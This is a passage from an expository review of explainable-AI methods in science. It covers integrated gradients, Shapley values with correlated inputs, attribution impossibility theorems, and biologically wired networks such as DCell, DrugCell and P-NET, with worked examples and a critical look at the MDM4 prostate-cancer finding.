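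Integrated gradients also starts from a baseline $x'$. It moves in a straight line to the actual input $x$, averages the slope of the function with respect to input $j$ along the way, and multiplies by the distance that input $j$ has travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha.$$

For gene 1, the slope is $x_3 + x_4$, which rises from 0 to 2 along the line and averages 1, so the score is 1. All the scores match the Shapley values here, but the two methods can differ. For the function $x_1^2 x_2$ at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives scores of 2/3 and 1/3, while the Shapley values are 1/2 each.

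Integrated gradients is an input-output explanation, even though a computer finds these slopes by working backwards through the hidden nodes. The slopes depend only on the function the network computes, and the scientist could estimate them by changing each input slightly and running the network again. Networks A and B, which compute the same growth with different hidden nodes, therefore get identical scores. *PerturbNet predicts single-cell responses to unseen chemical and genetic perturbations* applies integrated gradients to a network that predicts how drugs and genetic changes affect cells, to find which features of a drug or genetic change matter.

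The scores depend heavily on the baseline. If the scientist compares her cell with one whose four genes all have an activity of 1, only gene 2 differs, so it gets the whole difference in growth, a score of 2, and the other three genes get 0. Both sets of scores are valid. The earlier set explains why the cell grows at all, and this one explains why it grows more than a typical cell.

### Two inputs that always agree

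*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses a small example to show how correlation affects Shapley values. The model is $f = x_1$, so it ignores $x_2$. In the data, $x_1$ always equals $x_2$, and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability.

The output at (1, 1) is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the two scores must add up to 0.5. In the ordinary version, learning $x_1$ raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1 in either order, and learning $x_2$ changes nothing, so the scores are 0.5 and 0. In the conditional version, learning that $x_2$ is 1 also reveals that $x_1$ is 1, so whichever input comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each input 0.25.

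The other methods also treat the two inputs differently. The table assumes that the true outcome equals $x_1$ and measures squared error.

| Summary | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance, ordinary | 0.5 | 0 |
| Permutation importance, conditional | 0 | 0 |
| Rise in partial dependence from 0 to 1, ordinary | 1 | 0 |
| Rise in partial dependence from 0 to 1, conditional | 1 | 1 |
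| Shapley value at (1, 1), ordinary | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shapley value at (1, 1), conditional | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients at (1, 1) from (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |

Conditional permutation importance is 0 for both inputs because neither adds information once the scientist knows the other. Conditional partial dependence rises for both because each predicts the outcome perfectly on its own. The two results are consistent because they measure different things about the same data.

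The ordinary Shapley values describe the model, while the conditional ones describe the data. The model $f = x_2$ makes the same prediction as the original on every case that ever occurs, but its ordinary Shapley values are 0 and 0.5. Its conditional values are still 0.25 each, as they would be for any other model that fits these data perfectly.

### Starting from a question about the phenomenon

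Freiesleben and colleagues think much of the confusion about these methods comes from computing a number first and asking what it means afterwards. They propose starting with a question about the phenomenon and working towards a calculation that answers it. Their property descriptors are calculations of this kind. In their example, an imaginary researcher, Laura, has real data on pupils in Portuguese schools and wants to know how language skills are related to mathematical skills.

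Laura first fits a straight line that predicts a pupil's mathematics grade, on a scale from 0 to 20, as $10.46 + 0.77x$, where $x$ is the pupil's Portuguese grade minus the average of 12.55. The line predicts 0.77 more points in mathematics for each extra point in Portuguese (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.91). Her neural network, which also uses attributes such as age and parents' education, reduces the squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, or the typical error from about 4 points to 3. The network has no parameter like 0.77 that she can read off, so she follows five steps.

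1. She writes her question as a property of the data distribution. If $Y$ is the mathematics grade and $X_p$ the Portuguese grade, she wants $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_p]$, the average mathematics grade among pupils with a given Portuguese grade.
2. She checks that a perfect network could answer it. Such a network computes $m(X) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$. Averaging its predictions over pupils with the same Portuguese grade gives what she wants, because $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_p] = \mathbb{E}[m(X) \mid X_p]$.
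3. She applies the same calculation to her actual network. It is the conditional partial dependence curve. She also needs a network that is nearly perfect to give an answer that is nearly right, which holds for this calculation.
4. She estimates the curve from a limited number of pupils. To have enough of them at each grade, she adds six copies of the data with the Portuguese grades shifted by up to three points either way, because she believes that performance and marking vary about that much.
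5. She quantifies the uncertainty. Part of it comes from averaging over a finite number of pupils, and part from the network's own errors, which she estimates by retraining on resampled data.

The curve rises clearly between Portuguese grades of 8 and 17, where the intervals are narrow. Outside this range the data include few pupils, and the true average could be far from the curve. Most of the uncertainty comes from the network rather than the averaging. The intervals also assume that the training method would find the perfect network on average over many datasets, an assumption that Freiesleben and colleagues admit nobody can test.

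In this example, the network teaches Laura little more than the straight line did. She already had the real mathematics grades and could have averaged them directly. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend the method when inputs are easy to collect but outcomes are hard to measure or lie in the future, so that scientists can use the network to fill the gaps between the outcomes they have. They advise against it when scientists can compute the property more reliably in another way. The example also provides a standard for judging explanations, because no summary of a real network can answer a question that even a perfect network could not.

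### Discoveries that began with inputs and outputs

Scientists also use these methods to choose their next experiment, which can show whether the explanation pointed to something real. One example concerns motifs, the short stretches of DNA to which regulatory proteins bind. *Cooperativity enables widespread role of low-affinity motifs in chromatin accessibility* used deep learning to find motifs that help open up the DNA around them, including many that bind their proteins only weakly. A traditional method, which scores how closely a sequence matches a template, marked many more sites. But the sites that only the traditional method found showed almost no specific binding, even when they were among its 5,000 highest-scoring sites.

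The researchers then chose a weak motif near a gene called *Btbd11*. Their model predicted that changing two letters of the motif would abolish its effect, and they made that change in living cells with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The measured effect differed slightly from the predicted one. The prediction came from inputs and outputs alone, and the experiment tested it with a different kind of evidence. However, the same team did both and edited only one weak motif. The problem also suits the approach unusually well, because the network's input is a DNA sequence, which biologists can edit directly.

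*From Prediction to Mechanism* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews further cases from plant science. In one study, researchers used Shapley values to find soil bacteria that might protect tomatoes from a wilt disease, then tested the bacteria in the laboratory and in living plants. In another, a model trained on data from 25 studies picked out 54 groups of bacteria that are common in disease-suppressing soils. Experiments with plants confirmed that disease declined as these bacteria became more common. The model had identified the bacteria, but biologists needed the experiments to learn that they strengthened the plant's own immune response rather than attacking the pathogen.

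Both models were random forests, which combine many decision trees, so they have no hidden nodes. Their success is evidence for input-output explanation in general, but not specifically for its use with neural networks. To show that the ranking itself helped, researchers would also have to test some low-ranked candidates and find that they fail more often.

Researchers rarely follow up with experiments of any kind. Of the six studies in Deng and colleagues' summary of the field, only the two on wilt disease and disease-suppressing soils tested their candidates in experiments on microbes or plants. *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology* reports that confirmation "remains uncommon" for mechanisms derived by explaining networks trained on graphs of drugs and their targets. A discovery also may not need an explanation. *From benchmark accuracy to pharmacological credibility* cites halicin,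 an antibiotic that a deep-learning model identified with little indication of why it would work. Researchers accepted it because it killed several pathogens and cured infected mice. Explanations of which chemical structures make a molecule antibacterial came later.

### When does an association show a cause?

Researchers often use attributions to look for things worth changing. *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that they usually assume that a change that alters the network's output would also alter the real outcome. But when a network predicts deaths in intensive care, a drug may get a high score only because doctors give it to the sickest patients.

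Freiesleben and colleagues accept this and reply that scientists can sometimes add what is missing. If the other inputs include every common cause of the drug and death, and none of them is a consequence of the drug, then averaging over them gives the effect of an intervention. For an input $X_1$ and remaining inputs $X_2$, the formula is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid do(X_1 = v)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,m(v, X_2)\,\big],$$

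where $do(X_1 = v)$ means that someone sets $X_1$ to $v$ instead of observing that value. The right-hand side is the ordinary partial dependence of the perfect network $m$.

In the pair of inputs that always agree, let $x_1$ be a nutrient that makes a cell grow, and $x_2$ a gene that the nutrient also switches on but that has no effect on growth. The ordinary partial dependence curve of $f = x_1$ is flat for the gene, which correctly predicts that switching it on by hand would not change growth. The conditional curve rises because the gene is associated with growth, but it would be wrong as a prediction of what switching the gene on by hand would do. The conditional methods that suit Laura's question would therefore mislead a biologist who wants to know the effect of that intervention, even though both want to learn about the world rather than about a network.

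This reply works only if the scientist has measured the nutrient and has some cells in which the nutrient and the gene differ. If the two agree in every cell, training could equally have produced $f = x_2$, and its curve would predict that switching on the gene helps. She cannot learn from any explanation of the network whether she has overlooked a common cause, so she has to know that from the science or from an experiment.

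### Which version to use when inputs are correlated

Researchers disagree about how to handle correlated inputs even when nobody is making a claim about causes. Janzing and colleagues defend the ordinary Shapley value because it is always zero for an input that the model doesn't use. They add that it describes causes inside the computer, where the inputs cause the output regardless of what happens in the world. But computing it requires running the model on impossible cases such as $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) shows that with two correlated inputs, many of the cases lie where the model had little or no training data, so the score depends partly on extrapolation. The conditional value avoids this but requires modeling how the inputs depend on one another, which can be harder than the original prediction. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations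 as feature importance measures* (2020) concludes that both versions have serious problems.

Chen and colleagues don't consider this a defect. They recommend ordinary Shapley values for explaining a model and conditional ones for learning about the data. They tested the first recommendation on loan applications, where changing the inputs with the highest ordinary values reduced the model's predicted risk of default far more than changing those with the highest conditional values. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) disagrees with this division, arguing that the conditional version is true to both the model and the data. This is hard to accept for the two inputs that always agree, because $f = x_1$ and $f = x_2$ have the same conditional scores, so nobody could tell from the scores which input the model uses.

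Correlation also makes rankings unstable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For example, the same two models fit the data equally well, but a faithful ranking puts $x_1$ first for one and $x_2$ first for the other. The paper proposes averaging the scores over many trained models. Averaging over these two gives both inputs a score of 0.25, which matches the conditional Shapley values.

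Real data produce similar instability. Deng and colleagues describe a test in which researchers converted measurements from 24 microbial community datasets into model inputs in eight ways. Random forests often predicted about equally well after different conversions. But when one forest used the amounts of each microbe and another used only its presence or absence, their lists of the top 25 microbes overlapped by only about 50%. If a biologist had followed up one list, about half the microbes she studied would have been missing from the other.

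*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defends attribution more generally. It traces many failures of attribution to choices that researchers leave unstated, such as the baseline or how they fill in missing inputs, and recommends reporting these choices. This would prevent many misreadings, but it can't supply information that the data lack. If two inputs always move together, a scientist can report every choice and still not know which input matters until she finds or creates cases in which they differ.

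### What a single score leaves out

Suppose a plant gets one unit of fertiliser, and a network predicts its growth. Integrated gradients, with no fertiliser as the baseline, gives fertiliser a score of 1. Should the farmer add more?

The score doesn't show whether more fertiliser would help. With only one input, it equals the growth with fertiliser minus the growth without it. If a plant gets one unit and growth is $f(x) = x$, the score is $1 - 0 = 1$ and more fertiliser helps. If growth is $f(x) = 3x - 2x^2$, the score is also $1 - 0 = 1$, but growth peaks at three quarters of a unit, so the plant is already getting too much. The slope at the plant's actual dose would show the difference, since it is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second.

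Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is very general. Their main theorem has four conditions:

- The attribution method is complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output under the baseline.
- The method is linear, meaning that when a function is a sum of separate parts, one for each input, each input's score depends only on its own part.
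- The input varies continuously, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that the question is about.
- The possible models include functions with any behaviour under consideration near the case in question, continued elsewhere by a few straight pieces. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

Ordinary Shapley values and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. Under these conditions, for every score and every behaviour near the case, some model has both. Suppose that a reader uses only the score to decide between two behaviours, for instance whether the output rises or falls. Let her sensitivity be the lowest probability, over all models with one behaviour, that she recognises it, and her specificity the same for the other behaviour. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

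$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \leq 1.$$

Flipping a coin already achieves a sum of 1. The theorem holds even if the reader uses the score in the best possible way, and real readers may do worse.

The theorem does not cover every method in this family. Permutation importance and partial dependence curves are not scores of this kind. Conditional Shapley values are not linear in this sense, because they can assign a nonzero score to an input that the function ignores. But they equal ordinary Shapley values when the inputs are independent, so the theorem still applies to them in that case.

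The theorem concerns the worst possible model, which training on real data may rarely produce, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks. They used five datasets of tables and three of images, and trained ten networks on each. They changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range, and used each method's scores to predict whether the output would rise and whether it would change much. Shapley values and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. The plain slope and two related methods sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did on the images. The image tests are less relevant to science, because scientists seldom ask what changing a single pixel does.

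*Local Additive Feature Attribution* has a reply to results like these, namely that attribution methods fail when people ask them questions they were not designed to answer. A Shapley value divides up the difference between a prediction and an average, and it does this correctly for the fertiliser. That defends the arithmetic, but not a common use of it. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry requirements had no effect on survival. Zero can also result from effects that cancel out, such as a requirement that helps in some combinations and harms in others. (If researchers simply keep or drop each requirement, though, it is not a continuous input and the theorem does not strictly apply.)

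The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is itself an input-output explanation. A scientist who wants to know what happens when an input changes can change it and run the network again. They calculate how many runs she needs to detect that an input matters, if she knows a limit $L$ on how steeply the output can change. When she samples $n$ random changes of size up to $\delta$ and looks for an effect of at least $\varepsilon$, she finds it with a probability of at least

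$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}.$$

For an effect of 0.01, changes of up to 0.05 and a limit of 1, five runs are enough for a probability of 92%. So the theorems are an argument against summarizing a function with one number per input, but not against studying it through its inputs and outputs.

The number of runs a scientist needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs she varies together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten inputs require about 20,000 runs for a probability above 90%. If a network takes 5,000 genes as input, she cannot test every combination. She has to decide in advance which genes to change together, which requires some idea of which ones belong to the same process.

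## How is scientific meaning built into hidden nodes, and what has been found with it?

Public databases such as Reactome and the Gene Ontology record which genes work together. Scientists can use these records to decide which inputs of an ordinary network to change together, or build them into the network so that its hidden nodes stand for known processes from the start. Where no database covers the phenomenon, a trusted equation or laboratory measurements can give the nodes their meaning.

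### Wiring a network from a database

To build a visible neural network, the scientist starts with a layer in which every input connects to every hidden node, and removes the connections that the database doesn't list. She does this with a mask $M$, a table of zeros and ones the same size as the table of weights $W$. It has a 1 wherever the database links an input to a node. The layer then computes

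$$h = f\big((M * W)\,x + b\big),$$

where $*$ multiplies the two tables element by element, $b$ is a list of constants that training also adjusts, and $f$ is a fixed nonlinear function.

For the imaginary cell, the database lists genes 1 and 2 under process $a$, and genes 3 and 4 under process $b$. Suppose the weights have these values at some point in training:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad W=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&1.1&0.4&-0.2\\0.3&-0.5&1.0&0.8\end{pmatrix},\quad M*W=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&1.1&0&0\\0&0&1.0&0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

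Gene activities of 1, 2, 1 and 1 give weighted sums of 3.1 and 1.8. If the constants are −3 and −2, the sums become 0.1 and −0.2. P-NET, the prostate cancer network in *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery* (Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues, 2021), uses tanh for $f$, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. In this example, tanh gives hidden values of about 0.10 and −0.20. The weight of 0.4 from gene 3 to process $a$ has no effect on the output, so training cannot use it.

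Databases also arrange pathways in a hierarchy, with small ones inside larger ones. The builder can add a layer for each level and use another mask to connect each pathway only to the pathways it contains. As a result, P-NET has only about 71,000 weights, while a fully connected network with the same nodes would have more than 270 million.

The builder still has to make some choices that the database doesn't settle. DrugCell, from *Predicting Drug Response and Synergy Using a Deep Learning Model* (Kuenzi, Park and colleagues, 2020), gives each named process six hidden nodes so that a process can have more than one kind of activity. The name applies to the six nodes as a group, and the wiring doesn't give any single node its own meaning. In *Phenotype prediction using biologically interpretable neural networks on multi-cohort multi-omics data* (van Hilten, van Rooij and colleagues, 2024),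 5,591 of the 10,404 genes belonged to no listed pathway, so the builders also connected every gene directly to the output. Much of what such a network learns can therefore bypass the named pathways.

### Filling a term in an equation

Sometimes a scientist trusts an equation but doesn't know one of its terms. She can keep the equation and train a small network to supply that term. A hydrologist, for example, knows that the snow on a mountain tomorrow equals today's snow plus new snowfall minus melt:

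$$S_{t+1} = S_t + P_t - m_t, \qquad m_t = g(T_t, R_t)\,S_t.$$

Here $S_t$ is the stored snow, $P_t$ the snowfall and $m_t$ the melt, all in millimetres of water. The network $g$ takes the temperature $T_t$ and the sunlight $R_t$ and returns the fraction of the stored snow that melts. If the store holds 100 mm, 5 mm of snow falls and $g$ returns 0.2, then 20 mm melts and 85 mm remains. The hydrologist uses the melt to predict river flow and trains $g$ until the predictions match the measured flow.

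The snow variable $S_t$ is a hidden node because the model computes its value, so nobody has to measure the snow. It still has a name, a unit and a rule for how it changes. Selby and colleagues distinguish building the structure of a physical process into the computation from only adding a penalty to the error when the network breaks a physical law.

The node's output matches its intended meaning only to the extent that the equation's other terms are right. Suppose the hydrologist trains a second network to estimate how much meltwater evaporates before it reaches the river. Each day's flow depends on melt minus evaporation, so the model can overstate both by the same amount and still predict that day's flow correctly. The overstated melt would use up the model's snow too early, which limits the error but doesn't remove it.

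### Training nodes to match labelled concepts

In a concept bottleneck, the node's meaning comes from measurements. If a laboratory has measured process $a$ in $P$ cells, the scientist can train the network to minimise

$$\frac{1}{P}\sum_{n=1}^{P}\Big[(\hat{y}_n - y_n)^2 + \lambda\,(h_n - a_n)^2\Big],$$

where $h_n$ is the node's value for cell $n$, $a_n$ is the measurement, and $\lambda$ sets how much a mismatch costs. If the node's value is 2.5, the measurement is 3 and $\lambda$ is 2, the mismatch adds 0.5 to that cell's error. With $\lambda$ at zero, this is an ordinary network. The scientist can also train the concept nodes first, freeze them, and then train the output on their values.

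She needs the measurements only during training. Afterwards the network estimates process $a$ from the genes, which is useful when measuring it is expensive. A node that matches its labels can still pass on information about the outcome that isn't part of the concept, a problem known as concept leakage.

### From yeast to maize

Most of the discoveries that researchers credit to named nodes come from networks whose connections are taken from a database. In 2017, one team used biologically wired networks to simplify measurements from single cells. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2018) gave visible neural networks their name with DCell, the model they presented in *Using deep learning to model the hierarchical structure and function*. DCell predicts how fast yeast grows after certain genes are deleted, and its hidden nodes stand for 2,526 parts and processes of the cell, called subsystems. They trained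 it on several million combinations of deletions, far more data than most medical projects have.

In 2020 Nikolaus Fortelny and Christoph Bock introduced knowledge-primed networks, whose hidden nodes stand for proteins that pass signals or switch genes on and off. When nodes have overlapping database entries, their scores can change from run to run, much as attributions for correlated inputs do. Fortelny and Bock reduced this variation with dropout, which forces the network to spread its computation across similar nodes.

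DrugCell appeared in the same year, from the laboratory that had made DCell. GenNet and P-NET followed in 2021. GenNet connects single-letter differences in DNA to genes and then to pathways, and van Hilten and colleagues later extended it to other kinds of data. In August 2026, Kontolati, Gladstone and colleagues applied the approach to plant breeding with a network for maize, in *Biology‐informed neural networks learn nonlinear representations from omics data*.

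| Network | Inputs | Named hidden nodes | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCell (2018) | Deleted yeast genes | 2,526 subsystems | Growth |
| DrugCell (2020) | Mutations in 3,008 genes; chemical structure of a drug | 2,086 processes, six nodes each | Response of cancer cells to the drug |
| P-NET (2021) | Mutations, extra copies and deletions of genes | 9,229 genes and 3,073 pathways | Primary or metastatic prostate cancer |
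| GenNet, extended (2024) | Chemical marks on DNA; activity of 10,404 genes | 10,404 genes; 371 pathways and pathway groups in some versions | Smoking, age or cholesterol |
| Maize network (2026) | About 20,000 DNA markers | About 1,000 genes | Flowering time |

### Scoring the named nodes

A scientist needs a way to find which of a network's thousands of named nodes matter. Elmarakeby and colleagues use DeepLIFT, which compares the network's output for a patient with its output for a reference case and divides the difference among the nodes of a layer.

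Suppose a small network's output depends on two pathway nodes. The network doubles the first node's value, adds the second's, and turns the sum into a probability with the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-z})$. In the reference case, both nodes are at 0 and the probability is 0.5. For a patient with node values of 0.6 and −0.2, the sum is $1.2 - 0.2 = 1$ and the probability is 0.731. DeepLIFT splits the rise of 0.231 in proportion to each node's part of the sum, so the first node scores 0.277 and the second −0.046.

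To get one score per node, Elmarakeby and colleagues add up its scores over all test patients and drop the sign of the total. This can hide a node whose effect varies between patients. If a pathway raises the predicted risk in half the patients and lowers it equally in the other half, its total is zero, however much the network relies on it. They also divide the score of any node with unusually many connections by the number of connections, which would otherwise inflate its score.

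DeepLIFT's dependence on a network's internals is a fault in an input-output explanation, but a node importance score has to depend on them.

GenNet calculates a gene's score from the network's weights alone. If a gene node has a weight of 0.5 to its pathway, and the pathway has a weight of 0.4 to the output, the gene scores $|0.5| \times |0.4| = 0.2$. If the only other gene scores 0.1, the first gene's share of the total is two thirds. Van Hilten and colleagues compare these shares because raw weights from separately trained networks are not comparable. The scores don't account for how much a node's value varies from person to person, so a gene can score high while explaining few of the differences between people.

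DCell and DrugCell score each subsystem by its relative local improvement in predictive power, which is how much better the values of its nodes predict the outcome than the values of the smaller subsystems that feed into it. If the correlation with the outcome rises from 0.40 to 0.50, the relative improvement is 25%. A subsystem that merely passes on the signal of one decisive part would score about zero, but DeepLIFT could rank it near the top, so "important" means different things across these papers.

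### P-NET and the gene *MDM4*

The best-known discovery credited to a visible network came from P-NET. Elmarakeby and colleagues trained it on data from 1,013 prostate cancer patients to distinguish 680 primary tumours from 333 advanced cancers that kept growing despite treatment to block male hormones. *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks* gives the network's size as 9,229 genes and 3,073 pathways, while the original paper reports 3,007 pathways.

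In P-NET, each gene has three inputs, which record whether the tumour has a mutation in the gene, many extra copies of it, or a deletion. A hidden node for each gene combines its three inputs, and five layers of pathway nodes follow. P-NET makes a separate prediction from every hidden layer and averages them, so a gene node can influence the result without acting through the pathway nodes.

Several of the top-ranked genes, including *AR*, *PTEN*, *RB1* and *TP53*, were already known to drive prostate cancer. *MDM4* was less expected. Its protein blocks p53, which is made from *TP53* and stops damaged cells from dividing. Extra copies of *MDM4* could therefore disable p53 in a tumour whose *TP53* gene is intact. Elmarakeby and colleagues noticed that related pathways ranked highly in several layers, traced them down to the genes, and chose *MDM4* for laboratory work.

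The researchers first checked *MDM4* in data from an earlier experiment that had made prostate cancer cells overexpress 17,255 genetic sequences, one per cell. Overexpression of *MDM4* was associated with resistance to enzalutamide, a common drug for advanced prostate cancer. They then disabled *MDM4* with CRISPR in four lines of prostate cancer cells, which after 12 days had 50 to 80% fewer living cells than the controls. Finally, they tested a drug that blocks the MDM4 protein and the related MDM2. Cells with an intact *TP53* gene were more sensitive to it than cells with a mutated one, as expected from the biology.

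These experiments are good evidence that some prostate cancer cells depend on *MDM4*. The drug comparison is the weakest, because the drug has two targets and at least four of the five lines with intact *TP53* are variants of a single line, LNCaP. None of the experiments tests P-NET's ranking, because the team didn't test low-ranked genes in the same way.

### Would attribution have found *MDM4* without the gene nodes?

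The node for a gene in P-NET computes

$$h = \tanh(w_1 x_{\text{mut}} + w_2 x_{\text{amp}} + w_3 x_{\text{del}} + b),$$

where the three inputs stand for mutation, extra copies and deletion. These inputs affect the output only through this node. DeepLIFT passes the whole of a node's score back to the inputs that changed it, so

$$C_{\text{node}} = C_{\text{mut}} + C_{\text{amp}} + C_{\text{del}}.$$

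A scientist could therefore ignore the hidden nodes, compute attributions for the inputs, and add up each gene's three attributions. Before the adjustment for heavily connected nodes, this would give the same gene ranking, with *MDM4* in the same place. The same holds for the smoking network of van Hilten and colleagues, where the gene *GPR15* came first or second in every test, mostly because of its measured activity, which is itself an input.

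This equality applies to attributions computed on P-NET. An ordinary network trained on the same patients might rank the genes differently. But finding *MDM4* did not require a subtle method. Elmarakeby and colleagues also report a chi-squared test comparing how often the gene has many extra copies in the two groups. If the groups did not differ, the chance of a result at least as large as theirs, 40.8, would be roughly 2 in 10 billion, so it would remain convincing even after correcting for testing all 9,229 genes.

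Later results from P-NET's own group point the same way. In *Simulation and empirical evaluation of biologically-informed neural network performance*, Miller, Roman and colleagues (2025) created artificial datasets in which some genes differed between two groups on average, while others differed only in how they varied together. P-NET relied more on the differences in averages. With 1,000 samples, about the size of the prostate dataset, strengthening the differences in how genes varied together almost never improved P-NET's predictions. In the real data, P-NET's top-ranked genes had differences large and common enough for it to detect in simulations that altered one gene at a time. Miller and colleagues don't discuss *MDM4*, but a test of single genes tends to find genes of this kind.

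*MDM4* was not new to the field either. The P-NET paper cites a 2018 study that blocked MDM2 and MDM4 together in prostate cancer cells. Even so, a July 2026 review, *AI-driven precision diagnosis and treatment of prostate cancer*, credits P-NET with revealing *MDM4* as a potential target.

There is a stronger case that the pathway nodes helped than that the gene nodes did. Extra copies usually cover a long stretch of DNA, so simply counting them may rank a harmless neighbour of *MDM4* as highly as *MDM4* itself. The network connects *MDM4* to pathways involving p53, which also receive other evidence from the same tumours, and this could help distinguish *MDM4* from its neighbours. The pathways also gave researchers a reason to compare cells with intact and mutated *TP53*. But a scientist could take the top genes from an ordinary network and check whether they cluster in a listed pathway.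 Kuenzi and colleagues mention an earlier team that did this with a network that predicts drug response, though the team didn't test the pathways in experiments.

### When a pathway score adds information

A pathway's score can differ from the sum of its genes' attributions when pathways share genes. Suppose that gene 2 belongs to both processes and that the output is simply $h_a + h_b$, with

$$h_a = x_1 + u\,x_2, \qquad h_b = (1-u)\,x_2 + x_3 + x_4.$$

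The attribution for gene 2 cannot show how much of its effect runs through each process. The node importance scores can, because they depend on $u$. But the output is $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4$ for any value of $u$, so the outcomes in the data cannot be used to determine $u$. One trained network might have a $u$ of 0.9 and another 0.1, so the extra information in the node scores in this example reflects chance differences in training.

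If the output is the product $h_a \times h_b$, changing $u$ changes the predictions, so enough data could determine $u$. Pathway scores are therefore most informative when genes act in combination and the dataset is large enough to show their combined effects. DCell, with its millions of deletions, comes much closer to meeting these conditions than P-NET.

### What DCell and DrugCell found

In DCell, Ma and colleagues found that 484 subsystems accounted for 80% of the importance for predicting growth, and that some of them followed Boolean logic (rules built from "and", "or" and "not"). To study one deletion, a biologist can look directly at the subsystem nodes. *Incorporating biological structure into machine learning models in biomedicine* explains that a high output from a node suggests the deletion strongly affects that subsystem.

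Running the network would reveal a Boolean rule that adding up attributions would miss. If growth stops only when two genes are both missing, four runs are enough to show it, one for each combination of present and missing genes. But those runs can't show where in the cell the two effects combine. DCell places the rule in a particular subsystem, a claim biologists can check by measuring that subsystem.

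Kuenzi and colleagues used DrugCell's highest-scoring processes to choose drug combinations. For the cancer drug paclitaxel, several of these processes involved the cell's use of sugar. The team combined paclitaxel with a substance that blocks the breakdown of sugar, and the pair worked much better than either alone in one line of lung cancer cells. The second-highest process involved the disposal of proteins, but a drug that interferes with disposal weakened paclitaxel's effect. Kuenzi and colleagues found an explanation for this in other research and counted the result as support. However, the score does not indicate whether interfering with a process will strengthen or weaken a drug's effect, so either result could have counted in its favour.

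The systematic test by Kuenzi and colleagues is more convincing. They disabled each drug's target together with genes from the five top-scoring processes, and compared the effect with disabling the target together with genes from random, unimportant processes. For two drugs, trametinib and olaparib, disabling the chosen genes killed significantly more cells. For the third, nutlin-3, it did no better than disabling the random ones. Kuenzi and colleagues had expected this, because nutlin-3 activates p53 while their experiment removed it, but this difference also made the experiment a poor test of the prediction for nutlin-3.

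Grouped attributions from an ordinary network might have suggested the same experiments, but Kuenzi and colleagues did not test this. They compared DrugCell with pathways whose genes were more or less active in sensitive cells, and the drug combinations based on those pathways did not make paclitaxel more effective. That comparison changed the data as well as the method, since DrugCell was trained on mutations and the other pathways came from gene activity. A fairer comparison would take the ordinary network they had already trained with the same numbers of nodes and connections as DrugCell, add up its attributions by process, and test the top candidates from both networks.

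### A maize network from 2026

Kontolati and colleagues report that their maize network points to genes that standard methods may miss. Those methods test whether DNA markers or gene activity are linked to a trait. The maize network takes DNA markers as inputs, passes them through nodes named after genes, and predicts when the plant flowers. The team ranked the genes by how sensitive the prediction is to each one.

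A linear regression first selected about 1,000 maize genes whose activity helped to predict the trait, and only these became nodes in the network. Such a regression considers many genes together, so it can find some that tests of single genes miss, and this step may account for part of the result. If each marker connects to just one gene, a scientist can again add up the markers' attributions by gene. The nodes can add something only where genes share markers or act in combination.

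The maize study also produced a result that an input-output explanation could not provide. The values of the most sensitive gene nodes correlate strongly with the measured activity of the genes they are named after, although the network was never trained to predict those measurements. The wiring alone made some correlation likely, because the team had connected each gene node to markers that predict the gene's activity. But the wiring did not determine the weights, so the network could have combined the markers in a way that did not track the gene's activity. A breeder could use such a node to estimate a gene's activity in plants where nobody has measured it.

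### The case for named nodes

*VISABLE MACHINE LEARNING*, from the Ideker Lab, which developed DCell and DrugCell, presents networks with named nodes as a way to combine the power of deep learning with an understanding of mechanism. Proponents can argue this without claiming that a named node finds genes no other method could. The strongest example of the approach is DrugCell's analysis of etoposide, a drug that damages DNA.

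Kuenzi and colleagues could roughly reproduce part of the network's computation with a rule about six genes in two signalling pathways. Each gene is mutated in fewer than 9% of the cell lines and is only weakly associated with whether a cell will respond, with an odds ratio below 2 (1 means no association). The combined rule has an odds ratio of 7.8. A ranking of single genes could easily have placed all six too low to notice, but a pathway pools their effects and so gives biologists a hypothesis at a level where the evidence is strong enough to see.

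The pathways also led more directly to drugs than an attribution for a rarely mutated gene would have. Drugs against both pathways already existed, and in earlier experiments they had strengthened etoposide's effect in most of the cell lines tested. When the team disabled etoposide's target together with a core gene from either pathway, significantly fewer cells survived than when they disabled one gene alone. This did not happen with a gene from a process that DrugCell had not selected.

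Named nodes also let modellers and experimenters use the same words. A cancer biologist who reads "regulation of PI3K activity" knows which proteins to measure and which colleagues to ask. In *A systematic review of biologically-informed deep learning models for cancer*, Wysocka, Wysocki and colleagues (2023) argue that an explanation for biologists should rely more on biological knowledge than on mathematics, and that this is best done by building mechanisms into the network.

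Much of this benefit comes from the database, which a scientist can also use to group the attributions of an ordinary network. The hidden nodes also provide a value for each process in each cell, which she can compare with a measurement. Kuenzi and colleagues did this for DrugCell and found that the values for most of the processes they could check agreed well with measured protein activity.

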